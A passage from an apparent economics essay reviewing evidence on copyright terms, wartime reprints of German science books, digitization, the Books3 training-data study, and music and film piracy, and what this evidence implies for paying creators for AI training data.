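When Giorcelli and Moser extended the comparison to all of Italy, they found that longer terms were associated with fewer new operas. This is weak evidence of harm, because it's hard to separate the effect of longer terms from other changes at the time. Four other states adopted copyright for the first time in 1840, and the 1865 extension came with national unification. Giorcelli and Moser claim only that the extensions did little to encourage new work.

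Few operas lasted long enough to benefit from the twenty years added in 1840. The average composer was about 34 at a premiere and could expect to live another 29 years, so life plus 10 already meant about 39 years of protection. Of the 173 operas from 1781 to 1820 in Loewenberg's *Annals*, theatres were still performing 27 after 39 years. Those 27 were 4 per cent of all 677 operas from the period, and the extra twenty years were worth nothing for the rest. Even for an opera that earned the same every year, they would have raised the value of the copyright by less than 6 per cent at 7 per cent interest.

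### Old books under a long American term

The 1998 law kept American books published from 1923 onwards under copyright until at least the end of 2018 if their owners had renewed it. Books published in 1922 or earlier were already in the public domain, where anyone may reprint them. No author in 1922 could have known that the following year would matter, so researchers can compare otherwise similar books published before and after the cutoff.

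In 2008, Paul Heald compared old bestsellers that were still in copyright with ones that were not. Li and colleagues report that the copyrighted titles were less likely to be in print and had fewer editions. In *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, Reimers (2019) also found that copyright significantly limits availability. She estimated that readers lost significantly more from the 1998 extension than copyright owners gained, leaving aside any effect on new writing. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, a term one year shorter would benefit readers by a couple of million dollars a year. Most of that gain would come from orphan works, books that stay out of print because nobody can identify their owners.

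The evidence on prices is less consistent. Heald found no price difference across 287 bestsellers, but among 40 older books that were still popular, the copyrighted ones cost 41 to 81 per cent more. Reimers found that copyrighted editions cost 27 per cent more. Lunney estimates that copyright adds five or six dollars to the price of a popular novel in print and more than nine to a digital one.

Some economists argue that old works still need a copyright owner. If anyone may print a novel, a publisher that pays to advertise it or get it onto school reading lists will share the resulting sales with rivals who paid nothing. An owner can also protect a work's reputation. Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether a studio would have spent $125 million on a film of *The Grinch* if the character could have appeared in pornography or cigarette advertising just before its release. Akerlof and colleagues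 thought such cases were too rare to justify a longer term for all works, since trademarks already protect brands and a new translation gets its own copyright.

Heald found that copyrighted bestsellers were no easier to find than public-domain ones, and he took this as evidence against the ownership argument. Liebowitz (2023) objects in *Have We Misunderstood Copyright's Consequences?* that a catalogue listing doesn't show that a book sells. Print-on-demand firms can list thousands of old titles at almost no cost and print a copy only when someone orders it. Of 774 listed editions of old bestsellers in Liebowitz's data, 480 sold no copies in 2004.

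Liebowitz compared sales of novels that had been bestsellers between 1895 and 1950. In 2004, the 110 titles still in copyright sold an average of 8,799 copies each, while the 108 in the public domain averaged 2,320. The medians were 178 and 7.5 copies. The copyrighted editions cost 16 per cent more, though they were also longer and more often hardbacks. The simple monopoly model predicts lower sales at a higher price. Liebowitz suggests that marketing by copyright owners may explain why the copyrighted titles sold more.

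Age could also explain this result, since the copyrighted novels were newer. Liebowitz acknowledges that changes in language and morals could affect which books people still buy. Comparing books from 1922 and 1923 would largely avoid this problem, but his averages cover more than half a century. They show that some old copyrighted novels sell very well, but not that copyright is the reason.

His criticism of the data is harder to dismiss. A later critique, *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing: Comment*, reruns Reimers's model after correcting her data, which had undercounted sales of the leading titles and overstated free downloads. In the corrected model, copyright makes society better off instead of worse off, and its effect on the price of new books is small and statistically insignificant. Whether the 1998 extension harmed book buyers overall is therefore still in dispute.

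The dispute matters less for AI training than for bookshops. A developer needs one readable copy of each work and the right to use it, and gains nothing from marketing. A public-domain novel that sells no copies all year is of little benefit to readers, but a developer can still train on it. The number of works that are legally and practically available therefore matters more to developers than the number of copies sold, and a copyrighted work whose owner cannot be found (an "orphan work") is a loss to them.

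### Is a right to training payments more like a longer term or a first copyright?

Every extension described here gave more years to people who already had copyright. A right to payment for AI training would also add to existing rights, but the money would come much sooner, as it does under a first copyright. At 7 per cent interest, a fee paid five years after publication is worth 71 per cent of its amount at publication, whereas a royalty paid in year 81 is worth less than half of one per cent. The discounting argument against the 1998 law therefore does not apply to training fees for new works.

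The effect of a training payment on new work would also depend on its size. For the novel with $50,000 of expected royalties, a payment worth $166 at publication would match the value of the twenty years that Congress added in 1998. The payment would have to be worth about $21,500 to match what repeat performances could add to Giuseppe Mosca's fee at La Scala. The opera evidence would become relevant if the payment were near that amount, but a payment near $166 would give authors little more reason to write than a longer term does.

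Paying for books that already exist is closer to the part of the 1998 law that extended copyright on existing works. If developers could otherwise use the books for free, the cost begins immediately. The argument that windfalls do not finance new work applies well to a large publisher that can borrow, but less well to a novelist with no savings, who could live on the payment for recent books while writing another. Akerlof and colleagues set aside artists who cannot borrow because few of them owned copyrights that were about to expire, but many of them own recent works.

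A longer copyright term also extends the owner's power to refuse permission, which keeps orphan works out of print. A rule that required developers to get consent would keep the same works out of training data, because developers could not find the owners to ask. A compulsory licence would let developers use the works for a fee, but the collecting body would hold money for owners it could not find.

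## What wider access to existing works produced

The United States once ran something close to a compulsory licence for scientific books. In July 1942 President Roosevelt gave an official called the Alien Property Custodian the power to seize enemy-owned copyrights. By 1944 the Custodian held the rights to more than 100,000 books, and American publishers could bid for licences to reprint them without the German owners' permission. Biasi and Moser (2021), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, used this Book Republication Program to measure how cheaper access to older work affects new research.

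### Reprinting German science

Thirty-six publishers won licences. They reprinted the German text unchanged because most American scientists of the time could read it. A licence ran for six months, and the publisher could not extend it. The rights then went back to the Custodian, who could license the same book again, as Biasi and Moser (2017) explain in an early draft of the article. A publisher who charged too much therefore risked having a rival sell a cheaper edition once the licence expired.

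Publishers still paid for the right to print. J.W. Edwards, one of the two firms that won the most bids, sent many thousands of dollars in royalties to the government, officially for the original owners. The money never reached the authors, according to *A Wartime Natural Experiment About Copyright* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025), an economist's account of the programme. The programme otherwise worked much like an ordinary compulsory licence, with bids instead of a set fee.

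*Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018), a later and fuller draft, covers 334 of the reprinted books, 274 in chemistry and 60 in mathematics. Biasi and Moser left out physics because many physicists were doing secret war work and could not publish. The average book was five years old in 1944, and under ordinary law its German publisher would have had exclusive rights until 1995.

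Before the programme these books cost an average of $41.40, or about $1,300 in 2016 money. The reprints cost 25 per cent less on average. The price of Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry, which chemists used daily, fell much further, from $2,000 a set to $400, and J.W. Edwards sold more than 600 sets. Twenty books stayed at the same price and nine became more expensive.

The fall in price probably understates the change in access. By the middle of 1941 the State Department had banned payments to Germany, and the Nazi government had forbidden its publishers to ship new orders. For a library in 1943, the alternative to a reprint may have been microfilm or nothing. Any later rise in citations therefore reflects restored supply as well as lower prices, and a 25 per cent price cut on books that anyone could already order might have raised citations less.

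### How much more scientists cited the reprinted books

Biasi and Moser counted the new books and articles that cited each title between 1920 and 1970. English-language authors cited the average reprinted title 0.26 times a year before the programme and 0.57 times a year afterwards. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because American science was growing.

Authors who wrote in other languages offer a comparison, because few of them could use the American reprints. Their citations of the same books rose only from 0.30 to 0.39 a year. The English-language rise was larger by about 0.21 citations a year. But American research grew after the war while much of Germany's had been destroyed, so English-language citations might have risen more even without the reprints.

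Biasi and Moser therefore also compared the reprinted German books with Swiss science books. Swiss chemists and mathematicians belonged to the same academic world as the Germans and published mainly in German, but Switzerland was neutral, so the Custodian could not seize Swiss copyrights. English-language citations of the reprinted books rose by 0.39 a year more than citations of similar Swiss books.

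The paper's preferred estimate combines the two comparisons. For the Swiss books, English-language citations rose by 0.12 a year more than citations in other languages, which measures the general growth of English-language science relative to science in other languages. For the reprinted German books, the gap was 0.32. Subtracting the first gap from the second gives the programme's estimated effect, 0.20 citations a year.

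| Comparison | Extra English-language citations per book per year | Rise over the level before 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Other-language citations of the same books | 0.21 | 80% |
| English-language citations of Swiss books | 0.39 | 136% |
| Both combined | 0.20 | 67% |

The American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021) reports that the published article has the same combined estimate. Scientists had seldom cited these books before, so a 67 per cent rise amounts to one more citing publication per book every five years.

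The main weakness of Biasi and Moser's estimate is its small comparison group, 39 Swiss books against 214 German ones. Publishers also chose which German books to reprint, presumably titles they expected to sell. Biasi and Moser matched the books by field and earlier citations, which removes only part of this problem. Counting only citations of the German originals biases the estimate downward, because scientists switched to English translations as soon as these appeared.

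Two other explanations seem weaker. One is that American scholars avoided citing Germans during the war and resumed afterwards. Biasi and Moser looked for similar hostility elsewhere in American life and found that the share of operas sung in German declined only slightly in the Second World War, whereas it had dropped from 50 to 7 per cent at the start of the First. The other is that Jewish mathematicians who had fled Germany drew attention to their own books. Citations of those books rose faster than the rest, but they made up less than 15 per cent of the citations in mathematics, and leaving them out hardly changed the result.

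### Why a small price cut mattered so much

Citations rose by 40 per cent for every 10 per cent cut in price, according to Economist Writing Every Day's summary of the published article. In Biasi and Moser's drafts, the figure ranges from 38 to 46 per cent. In the 2018 draft, books whose price stayed the same gained no more citations from English-language authors than from others, which supports the idea that price drove the effect. However, publishers set the prices, and they may have made the deepest cuts to books they expected to attract the most buyers. Some of the increase in citations would then be due to how useful those books were.

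Library purchasing makes a response of this size more plausible. A modest price cut can lead a library to buy a book it would otherwise have gone without, which gives an entire department access. By 1956 reprinted books had reached rich and poor libraries across the country, while most Swiss books remained in the collections of Yale and Chicago. Lending cards from reprinted books show that scientists began to borrow them around 1946, and first loans peaked around 1955. Citations rose at about the same pace, and they rose most among scientists within 25 miles of a library that had the book.

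A 10 per cent cut in book prices raised citations by a further 88 per cent in mathematics compared with chemistry, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018). Mathematicians need little besides books and paper, but chemists also need laboratories. Free text would likewise do little for an AI developer who can't afford the computers to train on it.

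More citations do not necessarily mean more science, since a chemist who cites a German handbook may have stopped citing an American one. Biasi and Moser found that patents drawing on the reprinted books rose by 15 per cent, but that figure has the same problem because it counts only patents that used those books. The number of new mathematics doctorates is a better test because it does not depend on what the students read. After 1942, places within 25 miles of a reprinted book produced almost 0.8 more doctorates per year than before, a larger increase than in places further away. But libraries chose which books to buy, and a university that was expanding its mathematics department would have bought more books and trained more students anyway. Biasi and Moser acknowledge in their 2017 draft that the comparisons between places cannot establish cause.

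A randomised experiment gives some reason for caution. In a 2008 study, Davis and colleagues made randomly chosen articles in 11 physiology journals free to read. Scientists downloaded those articles more often but did not cite them more within a year. Biasi and Moser reply that a year is too short, and their own evidence supports this, since the citation gap between the reprinted books and the Swiss ones took about five years to become clear.

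The programme is good evidence about the effects of wider access to existing books, but it does not show how such access affects the supply of new ones. The books had already been written, and their owners were enemy publishers whom the US government had no wish to encourage. German scientists could hardly have expected the seizure when they wrote, and authors would not expect a wartime measure to apply to their next book. A permanent licence on the same terms could have reduced what publishers were willing to print. The effect might have been small, since professors draw salaries, but the study did not test it.

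### Baseball photographs on Wikipedia

The wartime reprints made books cheaper to obtain, but copyright might also hold back reuse of works that everyone can already read for free. In December 2008, Google Books put every past issue of the magazine *Baseball Digest* online with the publisher's consent. Issues from before 1964 were in the public domain because the publisher had failed to renew their copyright, while later ones were still protected. In *Does Copyright Affect Reuse?*, Nagaraj (2017) compared how often Wikipedia's volunteer editors used the two groups.

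Editors almost never cited the magazine before 2009. By 2012, they had cited each year's issues from before 1964 an average of 21 times, and each year's issues from 1964 onward an average of 10 times. The difference appeared exactly at the legal boundary, as the 1963 issues gained about 51 citations after the scanning and the 1964 issues gained about 17.

In a difference-in-differences comparison, the older issues gained 5.6 more citations per year of publication than the newer ones, or 135 per cent of the overall average of 4.2. Nagaraj writes in his abstract that copyright reduced citations "by up to 135%", but citations cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. The 135 per cent is the extra gain of the unprotected issues. The copyrighted issues had about half as many citations in 2012. When Nagaraj gave less weight to a few heavily cited years, the extra gain was 32 per cent, the figure he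 recommends as a cautious estimate.

Almost all of the difference came from pictures.

| Citations per year of publication, in 2012 | Issues before 1964 | Issues from 1964 on |
|---|---|---|
| For images | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| For text | 11.0 | 10.2 |

Copyright protects a writer's wording but not the facts, so an editor can read a copyrighted profile of a pitcher and restate the pitcher's record in new words. A photograph cannot be paraphrased, so the editor must get permission or leave it out. The publisher might have agreed to many such requests, but volunteers had little reason to make one for a single photograph.

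Pages about players affected by copyright gained 20 per cent less traffic than pages about other players. The gap was largest for lesser-known players, probably because editors could find pictures of the stars elsewhere.

Whether these results favour free use of text for AI training depends on whether training is more like paraphrasing text or reusing photographs. A model that picks up facts from an article and restates them does roughly what the Wikipedia editors did with text, and copyright hardly restricted them. But a developer must copy the article to train on it, and if the law requires permission for that copy, copyright restricts the use of text as it did the use of photographs. The magazine's text was also free to read because its publisher had agreed to put it online. If the publisher had kept the later issues offline, editors could not have paraphrased them so easily.

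### Scanned books and printed sales

Free access to a work may reduce its owner's sales, or it may lead new buyers to the work. Nagaraj and Reimers (2023), in *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works*, measured the net effect on sales when Google scanned books from Harvard's Widener Library. The scanning took more than five years and went shelf by shelf, in an order set mostly by convenience, so otherwise similar books went online at different times. Nagaraj and Reimers tracked American sales of 9,204 English-language titles.

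Sales of printed copies rose by 4.8 per cent after a book went online, and the likelihood of at least one sale rose by 7.7 percentage points. Nagaraj and Reimers (2019) had put the increase in sales at about 35 per cent in an earlier draft, *Digitization and the Demand for Physical Works*.

People seem to have discovered books through Google's search and then bought them on paper. Sales rose for obscure titles but not for popular ones, which readers already knew about. Sales also rose for unscanned books by authors whose other work Google had scanned. At Harvard, where librarians and a good catalogue already helped people find books, loans of the scanned titles fell.

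The result applies only partly to copyrighted books, because Google scanned only out-of-copyright works at Harvard. About half of the increase in sales came from new editions, mostly by small publishers who had found a forgotten text and could print it without a licence. Only the copyright owner could issue or authorise a new edition of a copyrighted book. The other half came from additional sales of existing editions, which could also happen with copyrighted books. Nagaraj and Reimers found some support for this in data on copyrighted books at Amazon.

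In their account, free digital access increases sales only if the digital version is a poor substitute for the printed one and helps people find it. Google Books met both conditions, since few people want to read a whole novel as a scan and every search result named the book. An AI model that answers a question from a travel guide without mentioning the guide meets neither condition. The increase in print sales therefore only weakly supports the claim that AI training will help authors sell books.

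### What a pirated book adds to a model

Evidence about AI models themselves is newer and harder to gather, because developers rarely disclose what they train on. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) avoids this problem by using Books3, a collection of about 195,000 pirated books. The programmer Shawn Presser assembled it from an illegal online library so that people could train language models on it. Journalists later published a list of its contents, so researchers know which books it includes.

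Jia and Nagaraj tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3. They gave each model a short passage with a character's name blanked out and asked for the name. In a passage from Rick Riordan's *The Lightning Thief*, for example, the right answer was "Grover". A model should be better at filling in the names if it was trained on the book's full text.

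Comparing books inside and outside Books3 directly would be misleading, because people are more likely to pirate popular books and also quote and review them all over the web. Jia and Nagaraj therefore compared books by year of publication. The illegal library was more active in some years than in others, and books from 2013 and 2014 make up almost 14 per cent of Books3. Suppose that Books3 contains 60 per cent of one year's books and 40 per cent of another's, and that a model names the character correctly 1 percentage point more often for the first year's books. If that difference comes entirely from the additional 20 per cent of books, being in Books3 raises accuracy by 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 percentage points.

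This method, called instrumental variables, works only if a book's publication year affects a model's answers through Books3 alone. That may not hold, because older books have had more time to accumulate reviews and study guides, and a model may have learned the characters' names from those.

A book's inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy by 21 to 23 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The increase was 7 to 9 per cent for Claude, Gemini and the larger of Meta's two Llama models, and the smaller Llama showed no detectable gain. The OpenAI models did worse than the others across all the books, which partly explains their larger gains. All these models are now several generations old. Meta is known to have trained Llama on Books3, but the other companies' use of it is inferred from these results.

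In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Matthew Sag objects that the finding is an artefact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. The second criticism is strong. Filling in "Grover" takes memory of one novel, and a model that fails could still write good prose or working code. Jia and Nagaraj themselves call the test relatively narrow. But it apparently does show that one copy of a book among trillions of words leaves some trace in the larger commercial models.

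The gain was larger for less popular books. A model can learn the plot of a bestseller from summaries, reviews and quotations, but for an obscure novel the text itself may be the only source. Lesser-known players on Wikipedia, forgotten titles at Harvard and poorer libraries in the 1940s also benefited most from access. Requiring negotiated licences tends to shut out works whose owners are hard to find, and would therefore exclude many of the works for which a model has the fewest substitutes. Where the owner is easy to find, however, the lack of substitutes lets the owner demand a higher price, as Jia and Nagaraj point out.

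### Training with and without copyrighted text

A more direct method, called an ablation, is to train two models that differ only in their data. A Norwegian national project did this with books and newspapers from the country's publishers. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding both kinds of text tended to improve performance on a range of Norwegian tasks, while adding fiction seemed to worsen it. Norwegian has only a few million speakers and relatively little text on the open web, so publishers' material probably matters more for Norwegian models than for English ones.

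The result for fiction is a reason not to treat all copyrighted works alike. It is also compatible with the Books3 result, because the two studies tested different abilities. Training on a novel can help a model identify the novel's characters without improving its summaries of news stories.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance a model loses when its training data excludes websites that had asked not to have their text collected. They call this loss the "data compliance gap". The gap was close to zero for general knowledge, but excluding the major publishers lowered performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. General facts appear on thousands of sites, so a model can learn them from those that remain, whereas a few publishers hold much of the detailed medical literature. The models tested had 1.5 billion parameters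 (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than leading commercial systems. In the Books3 tests, only the larger Llama model gained from access to a book, so results from small models may understate what large ones would lose.

Some developers have trained models without unlicensed text. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of text that was in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone reuse it. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, and these performed comparably to Meta's first two generations of Llama at the same size. Meta had trained those on unlicensed text with a similar amount of computing.

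Developers can therefore train a useful model without unlicensed works. It remains uncertain whether they can train a leading one, because those Llama models date from 2023 and developers have since moved to much larger collections. The open models were trained on at most 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Meta used more than 15 trillion for Llama 3. Openly licensed text is also free because its authors chose to give it away, so the experiment can't be used to estimate the cost of licensing the rest.

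These experiments remove whole categories of text, while the Books3 study concerns single books, and the two approaches can give very different values for the same work. If a hundred newspapers report an election result, removing one from the training data has almost no effect on a model, but removing all of them leaves it unable to identify the winner. A newspaper's archive may therefore be worth little to a developer if its publisher negotiates alone, even if newspapers as a group are worth a great deal.

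### Citations and model answers

The 67 per cent rise in citations and the 21 to 23 per cent rise in correct answers measure different things. A citation shows that someone used an old work in making a new one, whereas a correctly guessed name shows that a model retained part of the old work. A wartime equivalent of the Books3 test would have been to ask American chemists to complete sentences from Beilstein's handbook. They would surely have done better once their library owned a copy, but their scores would not have shown whether they had discovered anything.

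The studies also covered different kinds of access. American libraries got a lower price and a renewed supply, Wikipedia's editors got the right to republish pictures, and AI models got the full text of a book. Even if all three had led to the same percentage gain, they would imply different values for a training licence.

The closest equivalent to a citation would be a new study, product or piece of writing that someone completed with a model's help and could not have completed if the model had not been trained on certain copyrighted works. Ablation studies come closer to this than the Books3 test does, because they measure performance on tasks that people might want done, but they don't measure what people produce with the model. To value access to training data as Biasi and Moser valued access to German chemistry, researchers would have to give similar groups of people models trained with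 and without the copyrighted text, then count what each group produced.

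## File sharing and the supply of new music, films and books

The wartime reprints show little about how creators react to a permanent loss of income, and file sharing is a better test. From 1999, Napster and later its many successors let people copy songs from one another's computers for free. Copyright law had not changed, but owners could no longer enforce much of it. Waldfogel (2017) reports in *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age* that American revenue from recorded music, which had grown for most of the twentieth century, fell by more than half after inflation. If musicians and record labels respond strongly to expected pay, new recordings should have become fewer or worse.

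### The effect on sales

The best-known estimate of the sales that file sharing displaced is close to zero. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007), in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, observed 1.75 million downloads on two servers in the last four months of 2002 and matched the American ones to weekly sales of 680 albums. People download and buy the same popular albums, so comparing downloads with sales directly would mislead. They therefore used German school holidays. Americans copied many of their files from Europeans, and when German pupils were at home sharing music, American downloads became faster and more numerous. German holidays should not otherwise affect American album sales, so a drop in those weeks would point to downloading. They found no statistically significant drop.

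That result does not rule out some harm. The study's least precise estimates allow for a loss of up to 24.1 million albums a year, which is 3 per cent of sales and a little under a third of the decline in 2002. The five most precise estimates allow for a loss of no more than 6 million.

A bigger problem is that the method compares one week with another. A listener who had given up buying CDs by 2002 bought none in any week, so the method could not detect that loss. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf also tried to cover longer periods. The number of American file sharers fell by 12 per cent in summer, when students left their fast campus connections, so if downloading displaced purchases, summer's share of annual album sales should have risen after Napster. It went from 37.0 to 37.2 per cent. But this test could hardly have detected even a large effect. If file sharing had cut sales by a fifth, the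 summer share would have risen only to about 37.7 per cent, and it varied between 35.9 and 37.8 per cent during the Napster years.

Most other researchers found that file sharing displaced more sales. Danaher, Smith and Telang reviewed the literature in *Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms* and concluded that the vast majority of studies show significant harm to sales. At the high end, Liebowitz used data on the spread of broadband to attribute the entire fall in record sales between 1998 and 2003 to file sharing, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *The Truth About Piracy*.

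Rob and Waldfogel surveyed American college students in 2003 for *Piracy on the High C's* and found that every five albums downloaded reduced sales by about one, and possibly by much more. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf report that the students valued the albums they had bought at $15.91 on average and those they had downloaded at $10.66, which was less than the usual price of a CD. Many of the downloads therefore went to people who would not have paid. In a smaller group of students, downloading cut spending on recent hit albums from $126 to $100 per student and raised consumer surplus by $70. Of that gain, $26 was revenue the industry lost, and the other $44 came from wider access to albums that already existed.

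Peukert puts the range of displacement estimates for music, films and software at 3.5 to 64 per cent. The low figure comes from *Piracy on the Silver Screen* (Rob and Waldfogel, 2006), which found that students watched about one fewer paid-for film for each film they watched without paying. The total loss was only 3.5 per cent of paid viewing because unpaid viewing was still rare, at about one film in twenty. In music, only one download in five displaced a sale, but the volume of downloads was enormous.

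Estimates also differ because keen fans both buy and pirate a lot. *Movie Piracy and Displaced Sales in Europe*, a survey of six countries, explains that comparing heavy pirates with light ones therefore understates lost sales, so it follows the same people over time. The effect of piracy also depends on when a film leaks. ITIF (2015), an American think tank, cites research finding that films leaked before release earned 20 per cent less at the box office than similar films that were not.

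Economists still disagree about how much of the decline in music sales was due to piracy, though less than they once did. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016), in *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited*, argue that piracy contributed to the decline but was not the main cause. They had earlier pointed to competition from DVDs. Combined sales of DVDs and videotapes grew by over $5 billion between 1999 and 2003, while album sales fell by $2.6 billion. Waldfogel writes that most scholars in the field now blame unpaid copying for most of the decline. For the supply of new music, the cause matters less than the decline itself, because labels and musicians could expect much less money from a recording than before, whatever the cause.

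### Was music after Napster any worse?

Waldfogel (2012), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, measured the quality of the music released each year in three ways. For the first, he statistically combined a few dozen retrospective "best of" lists by critics, such as *Rolling Stone* magazine's 500 greatest albums, into an index of how many acclaimed recordings were released each year from 1960 to 2008.

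The other two indices use what people chose to hear or buy. One draws on American radio airplay from 2004 to 2008, the other on the gold and platinum certificates that albums earn for selling half a million copies or multiples of a million. Songs lose listeners as they age, so Waldfogel compared songs from different years at the same age. For example, if five-year-old songs had a larger share of airtime in 2008 than in 2004, 2003 gets a higher score than 1999.

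All three indices rose until about 1970 and then declined. The critics' index was still falling in the late 1990s but levelled off after Napster, while the airplay and sales indices rose rather sharply. None of the three shows the drop in quality one might have expected from the collapse in revenue, though the sales evidence for this period is thin because the certificates run only to the early 2000s.

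Musicians also recorded more. One database, MusicBrainz, lists about 50,000 new songs for 1988 and almost 350,000 for 2007, and by other counts the number of new recordings tripled between 2000 and 2010. The output of films and books grew too. American producers made about 1,200 feature films in 2000 and nearly 3,000 in 2010, and the number of self-published books rose from 85,000 titles in 2008 to almost 400,000 in 2012. But film and publishing didn't lose revenue on the scale that music did, so their growth isn't evidence that creators don't need the money.

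### When costs and revenue fall together

The technology that made songs easy to copy also made them cheap to record and sell. Launching a new artist's album traditionally cost about $1 million, according to a record-industry estimate that Waldfogel cites. An artist can now make a passable recording with a cheap microphone and a computer, and put a song on Apple's iTunes store for about $10. Such a large fall in costs can hide the effect of lost revenue on the supply of new music.

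Suppose a label is considering 1,000 albums. Their expected revenues are spread evenly between zero and $100,000 per album, and the label makes every album that it expects to earn more than it costs. File sharing then halves the revenue of each album, while digital tools cut the cost of making one from $40,000 to $10,000.

| Cost of an album | Albums made at full revenue | Albums made at half revenue |
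|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 600 | 200 |
| $10,000 | 900 | 800 |

The label makes 600 albums before the change and 800 afterwards. With cheap recording and full revenue it would have made 900, so file sharing reduced output by 100 albums even though total output rose. Halving revenue eliminated a ninth of the albums the label would otherwise have made, but at the old recording cost it would have eliminated two thirds. In this example, output rises whenever costs fall by a larger percentage than revenue.

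Waldfogel's indices compare the music of different years, so they can't show what would have been produced if revenue had not fallen. Film offers a rough comparison, because its costs also fell but its revenue did not collapse. Between 2000 and 2010, the number of American films grew about two and a half times and the number of new recordings about three times, so music did not obviously lag behind. But a film costs far more to make than a song, and nobody knows how much music would have grown with its old revenue intact.

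Labels are bad at predicting success, so the 100 missing albums are not necessarily the ones the public would miss least. Only 5 to 10 per cent of creative products earn back their costs, and many later successes came from projects that the big companies would have turned down. Independent labels' share of top-selling albums rose from 12 to 35 per cent between 2000 and 2010. Among bestselling books, the share that began as self-published works rose from zero to over 10 per cent between 2007 and 2014. The difficulty of predicting success is why cheaper production benefited consumers so much, but it also means that works lost to low revenue may include some hits.

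Part of the boom may be temporary. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Waldfogel suggested that authors may have been publishing a backlog of old manuscripts. He added that television was benefiting from a spending race between Netflix and Amazon that might not last.

### Indian film before the internet

To isolate the effect of lost revenue, researchers need a case in which piracy spread but costs did not change. Telang and Waldfogel (2014), in *Piracy and New Product Creation*, found one in India between 1985 and 2000. By the late 1980s the country had about 60,000 video parlours, small rooms where people paid to watch films on tape, and almost all of them used pirated copies. In the 1990s more than 30,000 local cable operators followed. Most showed two or three unlicensed films a day, often while the same films were playing in nearby cinemas.

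Telang and Waldfogel compared the box-office revenue of leading Hindi films with similar audience ratings. In the piracy years, revenue was about 31 or 40 per cent below its long-run trend, depending on the method. They report these gaps as 38 and 50 per cent, but those figures are differences in logarithms. The number of new films grew steadily from 1960 to a peak in 1985, fell until the late 1990s and recovered after 2000. Four separate counts show this pattern, including one limited to four regional languages for which the censors' records are complete.

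The supply elasticity measures how strongly the number of films made each year responds to the revenue a film could expect. The eight estimates range from 0.14 to 0.78, with the middle ones between 0.5 and 0.7. The ratings of the top films fell along with the number of films, so better quality did not make up for the smaller number.

The fall and recovery of Indian film production is the clearest evidence that piracy can reduce the supply of new works, but it is a single long episode in one country. An economic slump or a worldwide loss of interest in cinema is unlikely to explain the fall, because the Indian economy was growing throughout and film production kept rising in the United States, Britain and France. Television is harder to rule out, since it spread through Indian cities in the same years and could also have reduced ticket sales. The recovery after 2000 is also hard to attribute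 to stricter enforcement, which coincided with new multiplex cinemas, exports and sales of television rights. Producers made fewer films when they expected to earn less, and these doubts are mainly about how much of the lost revenue was due to piracy.

The number of films responded much less when Hollywood's revenue rose. The major American studios earned $9.2 billion in 1980 and $42.9 billion in 2007, both in 2007 dollars, largely because of home video, television and exports. Their annual releases increased only from about 175 to 205. Telang and Waldfogel put the elasticity at about 0.05, roughly a tenth of the Indian figure. They suggest that cinemas could show only a limited number of films and that stars took much of the extra money in higher fees. A star who makes $20 million a film would probably still act for less, so changes in the fee have little effect on the number of films. Indian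 producers had no such fees to cut when revenue fell. They were spending about $380,000 a film as late as 2010, compared with $15 million in the United States.

### Licensed services and Content ID

Governments and record companies first tried to stop the copying. New anti-piracy laws in France and Sweden raised sales, but the effect typically vanished within six months, according to the studies Peukert reviews. Courts shut down some sites, but others soon replaced them. Lawsuits against individual users did not curb piracy either.

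Legal services did more to reduce piracy. Apple opened its iTunes store in 2003, selling most songs for 99 cents each, but by then listeners had had four years to get used to free music. Streaming services such as Spotify later offered a large catalogue for one subscription, and Spotify's paying subscribers grew from half a million in 2010 to 50 million in March 2017. Unlicensed music consumption has declined continuously since 2010, though film and television piracy has been slower to decline.

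American sound-recording companies' revenue fell from $20.9 billion in 2002 to $12.0 billion in 2012 and had recovered only to $13.5 billion by 2017, all in 2017 dollars, according to census figures in Waldfogel's *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets* (2022).

YouTube's users often put other people's music into their own videos. Its Content ID system compares uploads with the works that owners have registered. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video or take a share of the money it earns. By 2021 the system had handled hundreds of millions of claims. Owners chose the money in more than 90 per cent of them and received billions of dollars in total. No one could have negotiated that many licences individually. Peukert notes, however, that such systems put enforcement in private hands and may favour large owners.

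### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI also makes new works cheaper to produce. In one experiment that Peukert cites, it cut the time professional writing tasks took by about 40 per cent. By the arithmetic of the album example, a writer whose costs fell by that much would keep producing as long as revenue fell by less than 40 per cent. AI may not speed up writing a novel as much as writing an office memo, and some revenue losses could be larger.

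A pirated copy of a song takes sales from that song, but it does not add a new song to compete with the musician's next one. AI output can compete with works that nobody has written yet. Demand for freelance translation, writing and graphic design has already fallen, and people have posted less on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow since ChatGPT appeared.

A closer precedent is the flood of cheap new songs and books that competed with established creators. Waldfogel finds that the total earnings of American creative workers rose in the digital era while average earnings fell, perhaps partly because more people were creating part-time. Consumers gained because they liked many of the newcomers' works. They could gain from AI output in the same way, even if fewer people made a living from writing. But they would lose if fewer people produced what a model cannot, such as first-hand reporting,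 which developers also need to keep their models up to date.

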